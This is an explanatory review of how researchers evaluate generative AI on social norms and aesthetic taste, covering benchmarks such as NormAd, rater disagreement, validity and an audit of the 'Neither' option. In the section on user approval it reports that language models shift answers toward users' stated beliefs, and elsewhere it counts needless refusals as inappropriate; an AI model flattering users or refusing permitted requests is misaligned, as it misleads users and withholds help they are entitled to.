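# Evaluating the cultural performance of generative AI: norms, taste and the validity of the scores

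## What is being scored, and why there is no single right answer

Most tests of generative AI models check for correctness, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. Researchers also try to score how well the output suits the people who receive it. These scores mainly concern social norms and taste. A test of norms might check whether a model, asked how to behave at a family dinner in Cairo, recommends what people there consider proper. A test of taste or a similar judgement might check whether people find a generated picture beautiful or a joke offensive, and whether an automatic score matches their judgement. Questions of norms and taste have no answer that is correct for everybody, so test designers have to decide whose judgement counts and what to do when people disagree.

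The demand for such scores has grown with the number of users. Millions of people now turn to generative AI for information, help with complex problems and companionship, according to *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026). Before a model launches in a new region, developers, users and regulators would like to know whether it will offend people there. Dev and colleagues worry about models that are less useful in some places than in others, safety filters that miss insults only a local would notice, and one dominant culture crowding out the rest. They also point out that fluency in a local language can make a model look more competent than it is.

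Developers of image generators also train on the scores. They fit a *reward model*, a program that predicts which images people will like, and then tune the generator to produce images that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model reflects the taste of a different group than the developers assume, the generator's images will too.

### Two questions with more than one answer

An ordinary benchmark consists of items, a reference answer for each item, and a rule for scoring a model's answers against the references, usually as the percentage correct. Dev and colleagues give "What is the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit?" as an example of a question whose answer does not depend on culture. It makes a good item because, assuming sea-level pressure, the question contains everything needed to reach the answer, 212. That answer will be the same next year, and a person who says 190 is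 wrong.

Whether a dinner guest should leave a little food on the plate depends on the country. The Cultural Atlas, an educational website that explains other cultures to Australians, gives different advice for Egypt and Ukraine. In Egypt, according to Scroope's *Egyptian Culture*, leaving a little symbolises abundance and compliments the host. In Ukraine, it may suggest that the guest did not enjoy the meal, and *Ukrainian Culture*, by Hrynovetska, Ohbaidze and Ivanytska, recommends finishing everything.

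Naming the country does not always settle which answer is right. Guests in China traditionally left some food to show that the host had been generous, but *Chinese Culture*, by Scroope and Evason, reports that this custom has changed as campaigns against waste urge people to clear their plates. A reference answer from before the campaigns would now misclassify some polite guests as rude. Evason's *Ethiopian Culture* links the habit of leaving a little food to the north of the country and warns that other regions may differ. Scroope's *Indian Culture* cautions that each region, language group and religion has its own idea of respectful behaviour. It advises unsure visitors to ask or to watch what others do, but a yes-or-no test does not let a model ask the host.

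Tests differ in how they treat the question of whether a guest should finish the food on the plate. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of everyday etiquette, bases a story on the Egyptian custom of leaving some food. Michael empties his plate at his friend Tom's dinner party to show how much he liked the food. The reference answer to whether this is acceptable is "No", although a Ukrainian host would understand the gesture as Michael meant it. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) describes a British guest at a family dinner in Ukraine. The guest can follow the local norm by finishing the meal and praising the host, or follow a personal preference for leaving some food as a sign of satisfaction, which is also the Egyptian norm. The paper gives the scenario no correct answer, on the grounds that either choice may be reasonable, and compares the model's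 choices with those of human participants.

Enough detail about the country, the region and the host might settle the plate question, but more detail does not help with pictures, because two people with the same information can rank the same two images in opposite order. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) had 15 people rate each of about 5,000 generated images on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", then picked out the pairs on which two viewers disagreed. A program that gives every image one score must rank such a pair the same way for both viewers, so it is right about one and wrong about the other, and its accuracy on these pairs is 50% however good it is.

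Some of that disagreement is surely noise, because people are imprecise with sliders. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs that a viewer had scored almost alike, their predictor's accuracy rose from 66% on all pairs to nearly 80% on the rest. But not all of the disagreement is noise. The predictor uses information about the viewer as well as the image, and on the contested pairs it chose correctly 61% of the time for viewers whose earlier ratings it had trained on, and 55% for new ones. Those results are only modestly better than chance, but careless clicking alone would not produce them. Beauty is in this sense a *subjective judgement*, on which competent people can differ without either being mistaken about a fact.

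Some people doubt that more raters or better statistics would resolve this. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, argue that art history and criticism developed the way people interpret art over time, to serve social purposes. They argue that it is not innate and that generative AI is already changing it. If they are right, even a unanimous panel's scores reflect the taste of a period. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, make a similar point about values, arguing that there is no "view from nowhere" and that quantifying anything imposes a frame of reference. They still want evaluations, and their paper is a guide to carrying them out, but the objection rules out a score that is independent of any perspective.

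### The vocabulary of measurement

Researchers call the quality they want to measure, such as norm adherence, the *construct*. The construct is distinct from the score, such as 74%, that a model gets on a test of it.

A *norm* is an expectation about behaviour that members of a group share, like the Egyptian expectation about the plate. People also use the word more loosely for what members of the group do on average. Psychologists separate the two senses, a distinction McDonald and Crandall (2015) take from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. A *descriptive norm* is what people in a group usually do, and an *injunctive norm* is what they think one ought to do. For example, most guests at a wedding might clear their plates but think that leaving a bite is more polite. The sustainability institute Hot or Cool adds that researchers generally study both kinds of norm as beliefs about other people,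 and such beliefs can be wrong. So a test builder who takes answers from an etiquette guide and one who watches real dinners could arrive at different reference answers for the same country without either making an error.

*Applicability* is whether a norm is relevant to a situation, which it must be before anyone can follow or break it. The rule about leftovers, for example, doesn't apply to a visitor who came only for coffee. *Conformity* is whether an action follows a norm that applies, as when a dinner guest in Cairo leaves a bite of food on the plate.

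Datasets usually record culture through a *cultural proxy*, an observable label such as a country or a language. The label "Ethiopia", for example, hides the difference between the north and the rest of the country. In *Cultural Compass*, a framework for sorting norms, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) use country for practical reasons and say that a larger cultural sphere or a smaller subculture could serve as well. There is some evidence that a culture looks more uniform to outsiders. In the five-country human study by Borah and colleagues, participants agreed with one another least when they judged scenarios set in their own culture.

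A *rater* is a person who judges test items or model outputs, such as any of the 15 people who rated an image for Maerten's team. If nine of 15 raters prefer the left image of a pair, the *majority label* is "left", and a test that uses it as the correct answer ignores the other six raters. The *response distribution* includes everyone's answers, as 60% left and 40% right. A model can score well against one and badly against the other. Borah and colleagues found that models could match the choice most people made, but the best correlation with the spread and uncertainty of human answers was only 0.24.

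A *model judge* is a language model that rates other models' outputs in place of people. Cheng and colleagues use one to identify the norms relevant to a user's request and another to decide whether the reply violates them. How good such a judge looks depends on how much people agree with each other, which varies a great deal. *Draw and Tell* (2026), which trains an image generator to describe what it draws, includes a survey in which 12 volunteers from the laboratory's own circle said which of two images had better fine detail, or that the two were about the same. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 48.9% of the time, while a person and the model judge agreed 47.6% of the time. The judge therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but people agreed too little on this question for that to be a strong standard.

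Raters in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) agreed far more often. They compared pictures made from the visual ideas of different language models. Their three judgements were unanimous for 73.8% of the 160 pairs and split two to one for another quarter. How much raters disagree therefore depends on the pictures and the question, so the rate found in one study can't be assumed to hold for others.

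*Reliability* is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated with other raters, items or wordings. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, estimated it for three existing collections of rated images, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the paintings in one collection, agreement was 0.19 between two individuals' ratings and 0.84 between the average ratings of two separate groups of about 23 people. For the photographs in another, the figures were 0.47 and 0.96. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each person, so a painting's mean score can be steady and still be a poor guide to what any one viewer will think.

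Many studies report agreement between raters as *Krippendorff's alpha*. A value of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, 0 means they agree only as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less than expected by chance.

*Validity* is how far evidence supports the meaning that people attach to a score. A score can be reliable without being valid. Maerten and colleagues took two popular reward models, which are supposed to predict what people like, and repeatedly reworded the prompts for an image generator until the images scored higher. People then compared these images with ones from the original prompts, in a study of 7,650 comparisons over 18 prompts. They liked the higher-scoring images less. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, the original images came out at 1016 and those from the reworded prompts at 959 and 922. Maerten's team was also testing its own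 rival predictor, which did better, so other groups should repeat the comparison. Still, this is the right sort of evidence for judging validity, because it checks the scores against the preferences they are supposed to predict.

### From answer keys to conversations

The early datasets on norms collected verdicts on short, everyday situations. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) lists Social IQa (2019), Social Chemistry 101 (2020) and ETHICS (2021) among them. Other researchers used opinion polls. GlobalOpinionQA compares a model's answers with those of survey respondents in different countries, and in 2023 Solaiman and colleagues observed that many evaluations of cultural values relied on the World Values Survey or on Geert Hofstede's comparisons of national cultures. Rao and colleagues followed in 2024 with etiquette stories from 75 countries.

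Image data has a longer history, which Maerten and colleagues review. AVA, from 2012, has about 200 ratings for each of some 255,000 photographs. Once text-to-image generators arrived, collectors favoured breadth. Pick-a-Pic v2 contains more than a million choices between pairs of generated images and HPD v2 contains about 800,000, but both datasets, from 2023, have only around two judgements per image. That is too few to distinguish a picture that everyone mildly likes from one that divides people. PARA (2022), for photographs, and LAPIS (2025), for artworks, have around 25 raters per image and record who gave each rating. Maerten's dataset does the same for generated images, with 15 raters per image.

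Since 2025, work on norms has moved towards open conversation. Cheng and colleagues object that people do not talk to AI systems in multiple-choice questions, and they cite a 2025 study by Serina Chang, Ashton Anderson and Jake Hofman in which accuracy on fixed questions poorly predicted how well people and models worked together. Their method generates 40 prompts for every norm. The prompts vary in what the user wants and in whether they name the country, and some cover matters the norm does not apply to. Cheng and colleagues also distinguish norms between people from norms between a person and an AI system. For example, a chatbot can give a guest bad advice about leaving food on a plate, which concerns a norm between people, and it can also be rude to the guest while giving that advice, which breaks a norm between the guest and the chatbot.

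Over the same period, researchers began to audit the scores themselves. Singh and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which small changes to a prompt, or to the way a model picks its words, could outweigh any real difference between cultures. Their own audit of the etiquette stories from Rao's team, published in November 2026, found that a single answer mixes up applicability and conformity. In an audit published the same month, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad had a model rate images as thousands of real viewers, each described by a short profile, and tested whether the profiles were the reason its ratings resembled human ones. On photographs, a prompt with no profile predicted the average human rating more accurately than prompts with profiles did.

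## Choosing what the score should mean

A designer can avoid faults like the one Singh and colleagues found in the etiquette stories by deciding what the score should mean before writing any questions. This is harder than it sounds because "following social norms" can mean knowing the norms, judging other people by them or behaving in line with them, and a model may do well at one of these and badly at another.

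### From a loose idea to a number

Political scientists have had the same trouble with democracy, which many want to measure but few define in the same way. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide measurement into four levels. The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. The *systematized concept* is the particular meaning a researcher adopts, usually as an explicit definition. *Indicators* are the procedures for scoring cases, and *scores* are the results. Dev and colleagues built their framework for AI on these levels.

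For norm adherence, the background concept includes manners, custom, law, tact and respect for elders. One score cannot cover all of these, so the test's designer has to choose. One possible systematized concept is that the model's verdict on a guest's behaviour matches what most adults in the country think a guest ought to do. This definition is based on the injunctive norm rather than the descriptive one, uses the country as the cultural proxy and treats the majority's opinion as correct. A suitable indicator would be a question such as Dev and colleagues' example, which asks whether it was acceptable for Chris to leave food on his plate at a dinner party in Brazil, together with a rule for marking the answer. The score would be the percentage of such questions that the model answers correctly.

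Dev and colleagues list this question under "norm adherence", but it tests whether a model can judge Chris's conduct, not whether the model itself adheres to norms. A model that answers correctly might still write a rude dinner invitation, so a designer who cares about the model's own conduct needs a different definition and different questions.

Suppose the model scores 74% and a Brazilian critic thinks this is too high. Adcock and Collier discuss a similar complaint about Mexico, which a researcher might give 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the ruling party first lost the presidency. Someone who objects to the 5 may mean that it does not reflect the researcher's definition of democracy, or that the definition is wrong. Adcock and Collier treat only the first objection as a question of validity. They want people to argue about the definition separately, with reasons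 tied to the purpose of the research and without claiming to know what the word "really" means. In the Brazilian case, better reference answers could fix an outdated answer key but could not show that table manners were the right thing to test.

Results can still lead researchers to improve a definition. In parts of Central and South America, governments won reasonably free elections but had little authority over the army. These countries scored high for democracy under a definition that mentioned only elections, so some scholars added the condition that the elected government must be able to govern. A designer who found that models were failing etiquette questions because the norm did not apply could likewise add applicability to the definition and score it separately.

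The right indicator may also differ from place to place. Adcock and Collier describe a five-country study of political participation that used party membership as the indicator in four countries but campaign work in the United States, where belonging to a party means something different. Similarly, a question about a guest's own plate makes little sense where everyone eats from a shared dish. A designer might instead ask about accepting a second helping, but would then have to argue that the two questions measure the same thing.

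### Competing definitions of cultural skill

Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, complain that researchers use "cultural awareness", "cultural sensitivity" and "cultural competence" interchangeably, sometimes within the same paper. They define each term separately. *Awareness* is the ability to produce accurate information about a culture, without inventing customs or lumping distinct groups together. *Sensitivity* concerns how a model's first reply frames cultural differences, such as whether it treats one culture's habits as normal and another's as odd. *Competence* is the ability to adapt during a conversation as the user reveals more.

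These definitions come from research on how people cope in foreign workplaces and universities. That research also covers motives and attitudes, such as curiosity about other cultures. Nejadgholi and colleagues leave these out because they do not want to assume that a model has any, and they keep what an observer can find in the text. For example, in Milton Bennett's account of how people become more sensitive to other cultures, the first stage is failing to recognise that cultures differ. A model can write that people everywhere are basically the same without going through that stage, and a rater can mark it down for the statement.

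Awareness, sensitivity and competence each need a different test. Factual questions are enough to test awareness. People with intercultural expertise have to judge sensitivity from the tone and framing of a reply. To test competence, the tester can hold back a relevant fact, such as a religious restriction, until the model has answered once, then check whether the next reply takes that fact into account. Nejadgholi and colleagues worry that developers will read a high score on factual questions as a sign of general cultural skill and release a model that isn't ready.

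Dev and colleagues divide the subject differently, into *sensing*, *scoping* and *fluency*. Sensing is detecting that a request has a cultural side. Scoping is working out which culture is relevant, and fluency is producing a reply that is accurate, reflects the variety within the culture and strikes the right tone. Scoping can be difficult because the clues may conflict, as when a user with an American internet address calls their home a "flat". If there are no clues, Dev and colleagues want the model to acknowledge the ambiguity instead of assuming a Western setting. For example, if a user asks how best to disagree with a boss in a meeting, the model should find out where the meeting is, because Dev and colleagues would expect frank advice for a Dutch office and more indirect advice for a Japanese one.

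This scheme is better for diagnosing some failures. For example, a model that gives excellent advice for the wrong country has a scoping problem, which Nejadgholi and colleagues' levels do not isolate. But the sample questions from Dev's team are all single requests, so they would not show whether a model can recover from a bad start.

Dev and colleagues also sort indicators by the evidence needed to score them. For a *knowledge-based* indicator, the scorer checks the answer against a record, such as a list of ingredients in a regional dish. A *perception-based* indicator relies on people's judgement of whether a reply is fluent or appropriate, so the result depends on who those people are. Etiquette is an awkward case because it looks like a matter of record but can go out of date. For example, one of their model answers still gives the older Chinese custom of leaving some food uneaten.

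Neither scheme explains what makes something a norm in the first place. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, try to do so, starting from *conventions*, which are patterns of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. In a simplified version of their notation, p(a | o, m) is the probability that a person with memories m responds to situation o with action a. Now imagine altering the memories, so that everyone who once said "hello" as a greeting said "duck duck duck" instead, and call the altered memories m′. The person is sensitive to convention if

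p(hello | o, m′) < p(hello | o, m) and p(hello | o, m′) < p(duck duck duck | o, m′).

In other words, the person now says "hello" less often than before, and less often than the new greeting.

Leibo and colleagues use *sanction* for any action or remark that conveys approval or disapproval, from a nervous laugh to dismissal from a job. A person is sensitive to a sanction if remembering a reproach for an action makes them less likely to take that action, even if somebody else received the reproach. In this theory, a norm is a behaviour that people across a society conventionally encourage, even among strangers, or whose opposite they conventionally discourage.

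If this is right, the best evidence for a norm is how people react when someone breaks it. Leibo and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd told Turkana herders in Kenya stories about a warrior who had let down a raiding party. The herders more often favoured punishing him, for example by criticising him or refusing to lend him an animal, when he had been cowardly than when he had just been unskilled. A test writer could use the same method to find out whether leaving food on the plate is a norm or only a habit.

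The theory also suggests that a written answer key will always miss some norms. People notice when a stranger stands too close, but they give different answers when asked what the proper distance is. Leibo and colleagues call such norms *implicit*, and a scorer probably needs human raters to detect violations of them. What is appropriate also depends on the role. A joke that suits a comedy-writing app would be out of place in a technical support app, even if the same language model runs both. Leibo and colleagues therefore reject a single standard for all uses, which they expect would produce bland models that please nobody. They also count needless refusals as inappropriate.

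### One request, several verdicts

Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example of a user from Japan who wants help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. Suppose a model replies that Japanese workplaces value formality, and drafts a letter in honorific language that takes full responsibility and offers no excuses. The user then explains that the colleague is an old friend who finds such letters cold, but the model sends back almost the same letter. Whether the model did well depends on how we define cultural performance.

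| Quality | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness (Nejadgholi and colleagues) | Pass | The information about formality and honorifics is accurate |
| Sensitivity (Nejadgholi and colleagues) | Fail | The reply presents a tendency as a rule for every Japanese workplace |
| Competence (Nejadgholi and colleagues) | Fail | The second letter ignores what the user said about the friend |
| Sensing (Dev and colleagues) | Pass | The model treats the request as one that depends on culture |
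| Scoping (Dev and colleagues) | Unclear | The user is from Japan but has not said where the office is |
| Appropriateness (Leibo and colleagues) | Fail | Friends develop their own expectations, and this friend dislikes formal letters |

A developer who tested only awareness could report a success, although the user still has no letter worth sending. Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the research they drew on is mostly about outsiders adjusting to a foreign culture. The user in this example is an insider who may well know more about Japanese apologies than the model does. Such a user might need help with the wording and could find lessons on Japanese culture irritating.

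### Norms, predictions, users and critics

A designer also has to decide whom the output should satisfy. Suppose a user asks for a speech for a cousin's wedding, including a joke about the groom's former girlfriends. If the target is following a norm, the speech fails when it breaks the guests' shared expectations about wedding speeches. If the target is predicting what a group would say, the scorer asks the model how many guests would object and compares the answer with what the guests report. A model could correctly predict that 70% would object and still write the joke. If the target is pleasing the user, the joke succeeds because the user wanted it. Finally, the scorer could ask experts on speeches to judge it, and they might find the joke well made or a polite speech dull.

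User approval is easy to collect, but it rewards flattery. Leibo and colleagues cite several studies in which language models shifted their answers towards beliefs the user had stated, and a test based on approval would tend to give such answers high scores.

However, human ratings can measure something other than approval, depending on the instructions raters receive. Leibo and colleagues point out that a company can treat its raters as a jury, telling them to apply its rules and set aside their own preferences. A rater asked "Which speech do you prefer?" has a different task from one asked "Would the guests be offended?", even if both are looking at the same two speeches.

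Relying on critics needs more justification, because it isn't obvious why their taste should count for more than anyone else's. David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) is the classic attempt to explain why. Hume accepted that beauty is a matter of feeling and not a property of objects, but thought it absurd to rank a minor poet like John Ogilby as Milton's equal. He argued that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good judges, people with sound sense and delicate taste who have practised judging many works, compared them, and put prejudice aside.

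Hume's answer to the charge of circularity was that good judges' qualifications are matters of fact, so we can recognise these judges without relying on their liking good art. He illustrated one qualification, delicacy, with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a barrel. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other good apart from a hint of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key shows that the two men could taste something real, whether or not anyone else liked the wine.

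A designer could copy this by planting small flaws in pictures and seeing which raters notice them. This is a reasonable way to find careful raters, but it tests only one of Hume's qualifications, since a rater who spots a sixth finger is not necessarily a better judge of composition.

Hume expected even the best judges to disagree sometimes. He thought a young man might prefer Ovid and a man of fifty might prefer Tacitus without either being at fault, and that people naturally enjoy works that reflect the customs of their own age and country. He also thought a critic of a foreign work should try to adopt the point of view of its intended audience. A panel of experts on wedding speeches would therefore still need to know whose wedding it was, and the designer would need to report how the panel split.

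### When a country is divided, or its norms are bad

Many existing tests decide whose norm counts by country or by majority. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined a handpicked set of about 20 and criticised six for treating countries as cultures. One of them, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. They also criticised six, some of them the same, for assuming that people within a culture agree. This second group includes the etiquette stories from Rao's team. The counts are only a rough guide, because the sample was not meant to be representative and one entry, COCO-LM, is a method of training language models, not a test. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, the people who built Social Chemistry 101 collected explanations that revealed varied reasoning about norms, but then trained models on the most common answers.

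AlKhamissi and colleagues want designers to record disagreement and let communities say which disputes matter. A designer who learns that a country is divided on a question can limit the claim to a group that agrees, accept more than one answer, or drop the question. Dropping disputed questions limits the test to matters people don't argue about, and a model is more likely to cause offence on the matters left out. It is still tempting because it raises agreement among raters on the remaining questions.

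The same person sometimes recognises two conflicting norms. Leibo and colleagues imagine a road where the posted limit is 65 miles per hour but other drivers expect 75. A driver might obey the limit one day and keep up with traffic the next. A question about *the* norm on that road therefore has no single answer, even for one driver.

A norm that everybody recognises may still be a bad one. Dev and colleagues warn that a test of adherence to dominant norms could reinforce an oppressive status quo, because people inside a community are often trying to change those norms. For example, Leibo and colleagues cite research by Linda Babcock and her co-authors, which found that women volunteer more often than men for necessary but unrewarding tasks, are asked to do them more often and accept more of those requests. If a manager asks a model who should take the minutes, suggesting a woman would fit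 the usual pattern, and a test of adherence might reward that reply. Leibo and colleagues say that "appropriate" does not mean morally good, and they note that people once considered slavery appropriate.

Dev and colleagues propose making the norms explicit. If a score is based on a written list of norms, developers can choose which ones the model should follow and override the harmful ones. They could not easily do this if the score were based on ratings of how appropriate a reply feels.

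This is a good reason to write norms down, but it does not fully answer the objection. A developer cannot remove an expectation that raters apply but cannot state, and the expectation about who takes the minutes may well be one. The developer also has to decide which norms are harmful, and Dev and colleagues say their framework does not determine when a model should adhere to a culture. A developer who overrides some norms should at least publish the list of changes, because the score then measures adherence to an approved selection of the country's norms.

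The objection is weaker against tests of knowledge. A woman travelling alone may want to know what people at her destination expect women to wear, whether or not she plans to comply. A model that describes those expectations accurately has not endorsed them. The danger comes from tests that reward the model for urging her to comply.

Critics have to make moral judgements too. Hume was willing to overlook strange customs in an old poem, but he thought it a real defect if the poem described vicious conduct without condemning it.

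### The interpretive objection

Some scholars doubt that better definitions would solve the problem. In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators usually treat culture as a variable to measure, when it is a contested space in which people make meaning. A central idea in hermeneutics, the theory and practice of interpretation, is that interpretation moves in a circle. A reader uses a single line to understand a poem, then uses that understanding to reread the line.

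Kommers and colleagues give three reasons why a fixed answer key does not suit culture. Meaning depends on the situation, so readers today experience *Huckleberry Finn* differently from its first American readers. Several interpretations can be valid at once, and what one group sees as bias may be another group's values. Interpretations also conflict, and resolving the conflict can be a mistake, since removing all the ambiguity from a poem makes it poorer. They compare marking a generated poem right or wrong to asking whether *Anna Karenina* is better than *Jane Eyre*, which people can answer, but only in a way that depends on the assumptions they bring to the question.

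Kommers and colleagues believe this applies to the technology itself as well as to its tests. A language model represents words by the contexts in which they occur, and it can usually continue a text in several reasonable ways. They regard this as a kind of interpretation, though not the human kind. Users then interpret what the model writes and respond to it, so the meaning develops during the exchange.

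In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) conclude that a model can be in tune with a culture only in particular exchanges, not in general, because the users are the ones who find cultural meaning in its replies. They reason from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a wink and a twitch. The eyelid moves the same way in both, but only the wink is a message, and an observer has to understand the situation to tell which it is.

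Kommers and colleagues make three proposals. Tests should run over several exchanges instead of scoring one reply to one prompt. They should include people, because a model that writes well alone may still work poorly with a human writer. They should also measure the cultural context, so that the result shows why a reply suited certain people in a certain setting.

These proposals would end the common practices of ranking all models by cultural ability on a single list and marking a model's reading of a poem against one official interpretation. A claim that a model has "82% cultural competence" would be meaningless without the people and setting it refers to.

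But the proposals allow a good deal of counting. Kommers and colleagues praise a benchmark with more than 10,000 human annotations about cultural expectations, and another that contrasts Chinese and American norms for viewers of AI-generated videos. A scorer could, for example, ask 50 office workers in Osaka to draft an apology with a model's help, let them request changes, and report that 34 would send the result. That test would satisfy all three proposals, and repeating it with a second model would allow a comparison.

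For the same reason, Orlowski and colleagues seem to go too far. A doctor's tact also exists only in particular consultations with particular patients, yet a hospital can observe a sample of consultations and find that one doctor is more tactful than another. The finding may not hold for other patients, so the hospital has reason to describe its sample, but it can still compare doctors. Adcock and Collier recommend a similar middle course for political science, in which researchers adapt their indicators to each context but still try to compare countries.

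Interpretive evaluation also has drawbacks. In an open conversation, what the user writes next depends on the model's previous reply, so no two models are tested in quite the same way, and a scorer needs more participants to tell a real difference from chance. Kommers and colleagues do not work through a full evaluation or explain what to do when two groups read the same reply in opposite ways. A scorer can report both readings, but a developer releasing one version of the model still has to choose between them. Leibo and colleagues would avoid some of these choices by letting communities customise their own versions. That would help a comedy forum and a kindergarten, which can use separate apps, but not two colleagues who share an office assistant and disagree about manners.

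## Testing norm adherence with fixed-answer questions

Closed questions are the easiest way to test norm adherence. The model picks from a fixed list of answers, so a program can do the marking, and researchers can give the same questions to every new model. But designers have to fit a judgement about manners into two or three options, and the model has to interpret those options as the designers intended.

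NormAd-Eti, the set of etiquette stories by Rao and colleagues, is a good example because other researchers have reused it and Singh and colleagues have audited it in detail.

### From an etiquette guide to a test item

Rao and colleagues took their norms from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas, chosen because it draws on community interviews and expert review. For each of 75 countries and each topic, such as eating or gift-giving, they gave GPT-4 Turbo the Atlas's text and had it write nine short stories, three meant to have the answer Yes, three No and three Neutral. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a rule of thumb for each story and a more abstract value behind the rule. The stories don't name a country, so a model being tested has to rely on whatever context the prompt adds.

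Each story ends with a question about whether a character's action was acceptable, and the possible answers are Yes, No and Neither. The question appears at three levels of context. For Michael, who empties his plate at Tom's dinner party, the levels are as follows.

| Level | Context given with the story | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | One should leave a little food on the plate as a sign of abundance and appreciation | No |
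| Value and country | Egypt; appreciation of the effort the host put into the meal | No |
| Country alone | Egypt | No |

When the model is given the rule, the question is close to reading comprehension. When it is given the value and the country, it has to work out how an Egyptian guest shows appreciation. When it is given only the country, it has to know the custom and recognise that it applies here.

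GPT-4 Turbo wrote each story to fit a label. GPT-4 then checked whether the stories matched their rules, and the team regenerated those that did not. After further checks, 2,633 stories remained. Crowdworkers from the United States, Mexico and India reviewed a sample of 300, and their majority verdict confirmed the label for 87%. They judged whether the label followed from the story and the rule, which does not require knowing the country, so an error in the Atlas or a custom that had changed would have passed this check.

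Rao and colleagues also tested how well people do. Two graduate students from India answered 480 items with the rule in view and got 95.6% right. For the value and country level, three students each from India, China and South Korea answered 12 items about their own country, and the majority answers were right 91.6% of the time. That figure could easily be several points off because it rests on only 36 stories. Rao and colleagues did not test people with the country alone. They could have given each country's items to people from that country, since few people know the customs of all 75.

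Models did much worse than the students, especially on Neutral stories. Even when shown the rule, five of the best models averaged 42% on these stories, while the students scored 98%. Rao and colleagues suspected that the models were overconfident and too inclined to agree.

### What "Neither" means

Alternatively, the models may have misinterpreted the option "Neither". To make a Neutral item, Rao and colleagues used a norm from a part of the world culturally distant from the story's country, so that the norm would have nothing to do with what the character did. Their instructions to GPT-4 Turbo gave "Irrelevant" as the intended answer to such a story. But the test gave the models the option "Neither" with no definition, which could mean that the norm does not apply, that the case is ambiguous, or that nobody would mind either way.

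One Neutral story in the audit by Singh and colleagues is about Maria, who arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The rule paired with it is about wearing neat clothes, which is irrelevant to the story, so the correct answer is Neither. GPT-5.6 gives that answer when the prompt includes the rule. When the prompt omits the rule and names only the country, Peru, GPT-5.6 answers No. This is scored as wrong, as Yes would be, because the correct answer still depends on the missing rule about clothes. Yet Peruvians presumably have expectations about arriving early and thanking a host, so a well-informed person would have good reason to choose Yes or No.

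The country doesn't provide a clue either. Maria's story was originally written for Austria, and Peru has no bearing on it. In the corrected release of the dataset, which the audit uses, a Neutral story is never shown with the country it was written for.

To measure how much this matters, Singh and colleagues tested seven models on the 2,615 stories in the corrected release. Five were small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the other two were GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the audit calls frontier models. The team used seven versions of the question, which they call instruments: the original, three that added a clause about the options, one with four options, and two that asked about applicability and conformity separately. Each version had three levels of context, making 21 prompts.

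Mean accuracy on the original question was 0.784 with the rule, 0.612 with the value and country, and 0.546 with the country alone. *Recall* is the share of items with a given label that a model gets right. Mean recall for Neutral stories was 0.470, 0.141 and 0.048 in the same three conditions, so the models missed about 19 out of 20 Neutral stories with the country alone.

The overall score hides this failure. The dataset has 943 Yes stories, 875 No stories and 797 Neutral ones, so a model that never answers Neither can still get 1,818 of 2,615 right, or 69.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, given only the country, scored 65.3%, the best result of the seven. It missed every Neutral story but got about 94% of the Yes and No stories right. Someone who saw only the 65.3% might conclude that the model knew little about etiquette abroad.

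The Neutral label explains only part of the decline. Mean accuracy was about 24 percentage points lower when models saw only the country than when they saw the rule. Neutral stories account for about 13 of those points. No stories account for about 9, because models accepted more violations when they could not see the rule. Some of these mistakes probably reflect missing knowledge. Given only the country, GPT-5.6 accepted 19 of 22 gift-giving blunders in stories about Latin America, while Gemini accepted one. The country-only question can therefore reveal differences between models when the correct answer is Yes or No.

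### Can a better question fix it?

One remedy is to explain the options. When Singh and colleagues added a clause saying that Neither meant the rule did not apply, mean Neutral recall with the rule in view rose from 0.47 to 0.80. But the models then overused Neither, and their accuracy on Yes and No stories fell from 0.92 to 0.79. A vague control clause, which allowed Neither for cases that were not clearly Yes or No, raised recall to 0.66, so part of the improvement came just from encouraging models to use the option.

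Defining all three options worked better. Neutral recall was 0.73 when the model was shown the rule, and accuracy on the other stories was still 0.93. But neutral recall was only 0.08 when the model was shown just the country, so explaining what "does not apply" means helps little if the model cannot see the rule.

The four-option version required models to judge both whether the context was relevant and whether the action was acceptable. This raised Neutral recall to 0.69 when they were given only the country. But models also labelled the context irrelevant for 59% of the Yes and No stories, where it was relevant.

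*Youden's J* takes both kinds of mistake into account:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Here, sensitivity is the share of Neutral stories that the models identify as Neutral, which is 0.69. Specificity is the share of other stories that they do not call Neutral, which is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41. So J = 0.69 + 0.41 − 1 = 0.10. This equals the sensitivity minus the share of other stories that the models call Neutral, or 0.69 − 0.59.

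A perfect model has a J of 1. A model that guesses has a J of about 0, and so does one that calls every story Neutral, since its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0. Unlike accuracy, J does not increase just because a model favours the most common label.
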